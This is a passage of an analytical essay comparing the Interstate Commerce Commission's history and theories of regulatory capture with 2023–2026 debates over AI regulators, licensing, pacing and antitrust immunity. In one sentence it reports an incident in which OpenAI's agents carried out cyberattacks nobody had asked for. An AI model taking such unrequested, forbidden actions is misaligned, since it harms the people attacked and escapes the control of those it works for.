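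Before the Act, a typical railroad had a monopoly on its short hauls and faced competition on its long ones, so its short-haul price was higher. To comply with the rule, it could lower the short-haul price, raise the long-haul price or do some of both. Gilligan and colleagues worked out which it would choose:

1. To attract more long-haul freight, a railroad has to accept a lower long-haul price.
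2. Under the rule, it must then cut its short-haul price too, and lose money on traffic where it has no competitor.
3. Extra long-haul freight is therefore worth less to it than before, so it carries less.
4. When every railroad does this, long-haul prices rise without any agreement among them. The exception is a market where long-haul competition is already perfect.

Short-haul shippers gain from this and long-haul shippers lose. A railroad with both kinds of traffic may gain overall. Gilligan and colleagues tested this prediction against securities prices from when the law was new, and found evidence of gains for short-haul shippers and some railroads. The railroads that gained most had a lot of short-haul business and were fairly safe from state regulation by farmers' allies. The evidence did not suggest that the Act helped railroads collude.

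This explains well how a law could please people on both sides, but it covers only the beginning. Securities prices in 1887 reflect what investors expected, and ten years later the Supreme Court left the short-haul rule with little force. Congress restored it in 1910. A bargain in 1887 is compatible with capture in the 1920s, and Huntington would only have to give up the idea that all the railroads lost from the original Act.

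### The standard of proof

The historian William Novak argues in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014) that capture theory rests on a short and outdated history of American regulation. He says that reformers worried about private interests corrupting government long before anyone spoke of capture, and that progressive regulation was partly an attempt to control corporate influence. According to a review by Philip Wallach, Novak rejects the idea that the founders of the regulatory agencies left them open to capture by neglecting their design.

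The 1887 rules against commissioners holding railroad jobs or stock support Novak on this point. But the founders could have seen the danger and still failed to prevent it. Huntington's argument requires only that the commission's supporters changed after the founders had finished their work, not that the founders were naive.

Carpenter and Moss ask for better evidence of capture. They compare a typical claim of capture to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on that alone. Similarly, an industry's failure to oppose a regulation may be a sign of capture, or it may reflect inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of getting any change through Congress.

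In a separate chapter Carpenter proposed a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should first state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. Huntington's evidence of the industry's efforts is strong, since the railroads plainly campaigned for the laws of 1935 and 1940, but his account of the public interest is weaker because he never established what reasonable freight rates would have been.

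The best reply is that an exchange of favors seldom leaves a written record, least of all when the officials are honest but come to depend on an industry. A test that requires proof of intent will therefore miss some real cases. Congress can also sensibly guard against capture in a new agency without proving that it occurred in an old one. Carpenter and Moss worry more about the opposite error, in which people assume capture and conclude that the only cure is to abolish the regulation.

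### Bankruptcy, deregulation and abolition

By the 1970s the ICC was failing to keep the railroads solvent. Penn Central, formed in 1968 by the merger of the Pennsylvania and the New York Central, went bankrupt in 1970, and several other northeastern railroads failed in the same period. Congress combined much of what was left of them into a government-backed company, Conrail, which began operating in 1976. The commission had also become notoriously slow. It took about ten years to approve a merger between the Rock Island and the Union Pacific, and the Rock Island went bankrupt a few months later, in 1975.

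Economists had been criticizing the regulation of trucks since the 1930s and of railroads since the Second World War. In *Rail and Truck Reform* (1983), the economist Thomas Gale Moore recalled their argument that ICC controls shielded both industries from competition and kept rates high. Defenders of the controls predicted that removing them would lead to chaos and then monopoly.

Congress passed two deregulation laws in 1980. The Motor Carrier Act made it much easier to start or expand a trucking firm and narrowed the antitrust immunity of rate bureaus. The Staggers Rail Act let railroads set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with shippers, though the ICC could still review rates where a railroad dominated the market. Buck (2025), in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, calls the result partial deregulation because railroads remained common carriers with a duty to serve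 the public.

The aftermath is some evidence of whom the old rules had helped. Trucking licenses that firms had traded for large sums lost nearly all their value, so the limits on entry must have been worth a great deal to established truckers. The railroads recovered financially when the ICC withdrew, even though their inflation-adjusted rates fell on average, which suggests that the ICC was no longer protecting them effectively in the 1970s.

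By the 1970s, railroads had little left to gain from regulation, which could explain why it ended for them. But truckers lost their protection while they were still benefiting from it. In *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, Paul Mahoney (2025) therefore looks to Congress for an explanation. He compares regulation to a long-term contract that both sides keep adjusting as conditions change.

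Until the 1970s, committee chairs in Congress held their posts by seniority, often for decades. They could promise an industry lasting protection in return for lasting political support, and close loopholes as they appeared. In 1952, for example, Congress stopped independent ticket agents from giving discounts that airlines were using to avoid fixed fares. In the early 1970s Democrats made it possible to vote chairs out, largely because southern chairs had been blocking civil rights and welfare bills. Mahoney argues that Congress could then no longer keep such promises, and that industries lost their defense against new competitors.

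In this account the ICC mostly carried out policies that Congress had chosen, so an industry had little reason to capture the commission itself. That fits the Act of 1920, which directed the commission to look after railroad earnings. The account is weakest on trucking, which was supposed to be the theory's best case. Congress passed a law that the truckers opposed, which went further than failing to protect them. Commissioners appointed by President Carter had also begun opening up the industry before Congress acted, which new rules for choosing committee chairs do not explain. Mahoney replies that would-be competitors constantly press against restrictive rules and prevail once political support weakens, though he accepts that economists' ideas had some influence.

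The ICC survived the laws of 1980 by fifteen years. It was still deciding railroad mergers and rate disputes when it closed on December 31, 1995, so American Heritage exaggerates when it claims the ICC had done nothing for two decades. Congress gave the ICC's remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation. In 2015 Congress made the Board an independent agency with five members.

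### Huntington's forecast and remedy

Huntington predicted that the ICC would eventually become unviable, and Congress abolished it 43 years later. Because he gave no date, his prediction was difficult to get wrong. He was right that the railroads' decline would weaken the commission, and by 1980 most railroads themselves wanted less regulation.

Huntington was wrong to think the ICC had alienated the truckers. By the late 1970s the American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters union were its strongest defenders. This new support may help to explain why the commission lasted so long, but it did not prevent the commission from then losing most of its power over trucking. Huntington could answer that the commission's opponents, who included Presidents Ford and Carter, Senator Edward Kennedy and many large shippers, had become stronger still. That would be consistent with his theory, though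 he did not forecast it.

Congress adopted only a small part of Huntington's remedy. When the Department of Transportation opened in 1967, it took over the ICC's safety work, much as he had wanted the Commerce Department to do. No cabinet secretary ever gained control of freight rate policy. The Surface Transportation Board spent twenty years inside the department, but this did not test his plan because the law barred the department from directing the Board's decisions.

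Huntington had also assumed that the government would keep controlling rates and entry under better management, but Congress ended most of that control. The Board now deals mainly with railroads, so it risks the dependence on one industry that he warned about. Its independence from the president is also in doubt, because its members have the same protection against removal that the Supreme Court struck down in June 2026.

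## How the ICC and capture are invoked in disputes over AI regulators, 2023 to 2026

Writers who warn that companies will capture an AI regulator usually have Stigler's theory in mind, not Huntington's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues observed in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) that most commentators on AI governance use "capture" to mean established companies supporting strict rules, such as licensing, to keep out new competitors.

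Writers who want a historical example do not always choose the ICC either. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), chose the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by his account never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. Boehm (2024), in *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation*, used the ICC but relied on the economists Richard Langlois, Thomas Gale Moore and Milton Friedman. Neither argument came from Huntington, though some AI writers may have read him.

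### Licensing proposals in 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that also called for licensing, administered by an independent oversight body.

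Critics accused the leading companies of seeking capture, since companies that expect to get a license are more likely to support licensing. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some of these accusations, particularly those from companies with their own interests in the outcome.

In a related debate about online platforms, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a Digital Consumer Protection Commission in 2023 and named the ICC as one of their models. Boehm replied in *Reason* that the ICC should be a warning, arguing that the railroads quickly captured it and then used it to limit competition from trucks. He quoted Friedman's view that sincere reformers join with interested parties to create an agency, and that the interested parties are generally the ones who benefit.

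Boehm is right about trucking, where the ICC readily licensed existing firms and made it hard for new ones to enter. But "quickly" is wrong, because the commission was refusing the railroads' requests for higher rates more than twenty years after Congress created it. Treating the ICC as proof that regulators fail at once overlooks the years when it relied on farmers and shippers.

### Studies of industry influence

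Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and the researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
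|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Management of the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These figures reflect what experts thought relevant after seeing a list, not how often companies use each channel or how well it works. Most experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture at the time. They also worried less about Stigler's problem than about its opposite, and a majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

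Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Applying this definition, like applying Carpenter's stricter test, requires deciding what the public interest is. The experts they interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

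In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and media reports, then searched 100 news articles for them by hand. They used 25 articles to check the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to measure how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and other laws. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications.

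Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, although they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their counts depend on what Reuters reports and on a very broad definition of capture. A company that breaks a privacy law has not thereby captured a regulator in Huntington's sense. The study is more useful as a catalog of tactics than as evidence about whom any particular agency serves.

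### The disputes of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to certain new AI models. A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The companies may well have influenced the final limit, but whether that was capture depends on whether the government needed the extra 60 days.

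In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit models above a computing-power threshold to a qualified third party, which would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei also asked for protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

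Anthropic had also raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

The argument intensified in September. On September 11 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for an AI Regulatory Commission that could investigate companies, make rules and impose civil penalties. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he also suggested licensing powers and compulsory funding by AI companies, but marked both as "not clear". Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that month to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to The Alpena News.

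At about the same time Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, slow down. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its own successors and by an incident in which OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
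2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". He also disputed METR's independence from Anthropic, and said that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that the term is, if anything, too weak, because big business does not need to capture rules that it created.

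Carney's complaint is closer to Kolko's history of the railroads than to Huntington's, because Carney describes the industry as in charge from the start. Who proposed a rule is a reason to read it carefully, but does not show whom it will help. Farmers and shippers also wanted much of what Congress passed in 1887.

Some critics wanted regulation, but not on the companies' terms. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answered that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious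 penalties.

The White House's first response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI firms signed on September 29 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration was also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

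In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, mandatory embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing.

Amodei also took positions that fit poorly with the charge of capture. He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of liability for harm, so a company that complied with the new rules could still lose in court. Erickson had complained in September that the first essay ignored product liability. Amodei's position on liability answered that complaint but not Erickson's argument about the cost of audits.

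The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stronger safety measures, supported both positions. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he called even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz, 2026). He worries that the rules will be too weak, as did most of the experts in the 2024 interviews, while Sacks and Erickson worry about rules that serve the leading companies. Both concerns could be right, since a rule can be too weak to prevent a disaster and still expensive enough to discourage a new competitor.

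### Rules that burden rivals

Boehm compared the ICC with a regulator of online platforms, and Erickson compared AI with the airlines. Unless a writer is named, the comparisons below between Huntington's ICC and AI proposals are inferences from the two records.

The railroads campaigned for the Act of 1935 because it restricted truckers. Erickson's column describes a similar danger in AI. He argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily and startups cannot, and that a federal approval process would favor Anthropic over startups and over Meta, which releases models openly.

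Fixed costs favor large companies, whatever anyone's motives are. Amodei's threshold would exempt small developers until they tried to build something near the frontier. This would help most startups but leave the burden on the few that might challenge the leaders.

The ICC comparison fails because an AI safety regulator would make different decisions. The ICC controlled prices, and a new trucking firm needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from it, so the commission could reject a safe firm because existing carriers were already enough. Under Amodei's plan, the government would assess whether a model was dangerous, but it would not set subscription prices or decide whether the country needed another model. A safety regulator could still keep competitors out through vague standards or long delays, but that would be a misuse of its powers, whereas the ICC had the legal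 authority to exclude them.

Speed limits on AI development come closer to the ICC's kind of control, because they restrict what a company can offer its customers next. If Congress limited only the most advanced models, competitors could catch up, but if it held every developer to the same slow rate of improvement, today's leaders would stay ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He has a point, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But a railroad executive could have made much the same argument for minimum truck rates.

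### Antitrust immunity for coordination

The ICC case fits best on antitrust. Railroads had been setting rates together, the Justice Department sued, and in 1948 Congress protected agreements that the ICC approved. The AI companies face a similar legal problem, but unlike the railroads, they have raised it before making an agreement. Erickson quotes Amodei as writing that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

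A regulator that approves agreements among competitors must both supervise the companies and protect their cooperation from the antitrust authorities, and these two jobs conflict. By mid-1953 the ICC had approved most of the rate-bureau agreements it had ruled on. An AI regulator with the same power could approve only what the companies had already agreed on, which would give them a good deal of influence over the terms.

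The purpose is different, however, because rate bureaus fixed the prices their customers paid, while a safety agreement could protect people who never bought anything from an AI company and whom competition does little to protect. That is a better reason for immunity than the railroads had, but it covers only agreements that make AI safer. A shared testing standard is easy to defend on these grounds, but a shared limit on how quickly products improve is harder to defend because customers lose the faster improvement whether or not anyone becomes safer.

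Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still think safety talks can go ahead with the right structure. Anthropic had earlier made a narrower request, for official guidance on what safety coordination current law allows. Such guidance would show how much of the plan needs immunity. Congress never tried guidance with the railroads, whose rate-fixing was plainly the problem.

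### Support and expertise

In Huntington's account, the ICC relied on the railroads for political support and needed their cooperation to do its work. An AI regulator would probably need companies' cooperation sooner than their political support, because the companies have the computing power, the models and many of the people who understand them. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and providing independent funding for people who work on AI.

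Embedded evaluators would give outsiders better information, but a company that admits them voluntarily can send them away. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, as Amodei wrote in his second essay. A law could let evaluators keep their access even if the company regretted granting it, but Karpf's objection about penalties still applies without one.

Sunstein's proposal that AI companies fund the regulator is harder to judge from the ICC's history, because the ICC got its budget from Congress. A compulsory levy might make the agency less dependent on friends in Congress for its annual budget. But it would tie the agency's income to the industry it was supposed to restrain, and the companies could still lobby to change the law.

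The political side of the comparison is mostly a prediction. A new AI agency would begin with the support of a widely concerned public, much as the ICC began with the support of farmers and shippers. Huntington's theory gives little reason not to create such an agency, but it does give reason to watch what happens once the public loses interest and only the companies still read the agency's rules. AI companies may not play the same role as the railroads, which almost unanimously supported the ICC after the First World War. AI developers differ in their products and in their reasons to want or fear regulation.

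### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in her case and struck down the kind of protection against removal that ICC commissioners had enjoyed. Sunstein would prefer an independent AI commission in principle, to reduce political pressure, but doubts that Congress still has the power to create one. He suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

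Congress could still copy the ICC's multi-member structure and expert staff, but probably not its independence. Huntington might not have objected, since he blamed that independence for leaving the commission with too few allies outside the railroads. But his remedy would not have let the Secretary fire commissioners or decide particular cases, whereas after *Slaughter* a president could fire the members of an AI commission over one decision about one company's model.

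Williams's objection that policy would change with each new Secretary therefore applies more strongly. An AI company would also find it easier to gain influence, because winning over the president could be enough. The September accord shows that the largest companies can take part in negotiations, but not that they obtained weaker rules than Congress would have passed.

Unlike ICC commissioners, who had fixed terms, presidents also have to answer to voters who may be frightened of AI. Sanders's cabinet-level agency would presumably be under presidential control from the start, so the ruling would change little for it. How strictly the agency treated the companies would depend heavily on who won the last presidential election.
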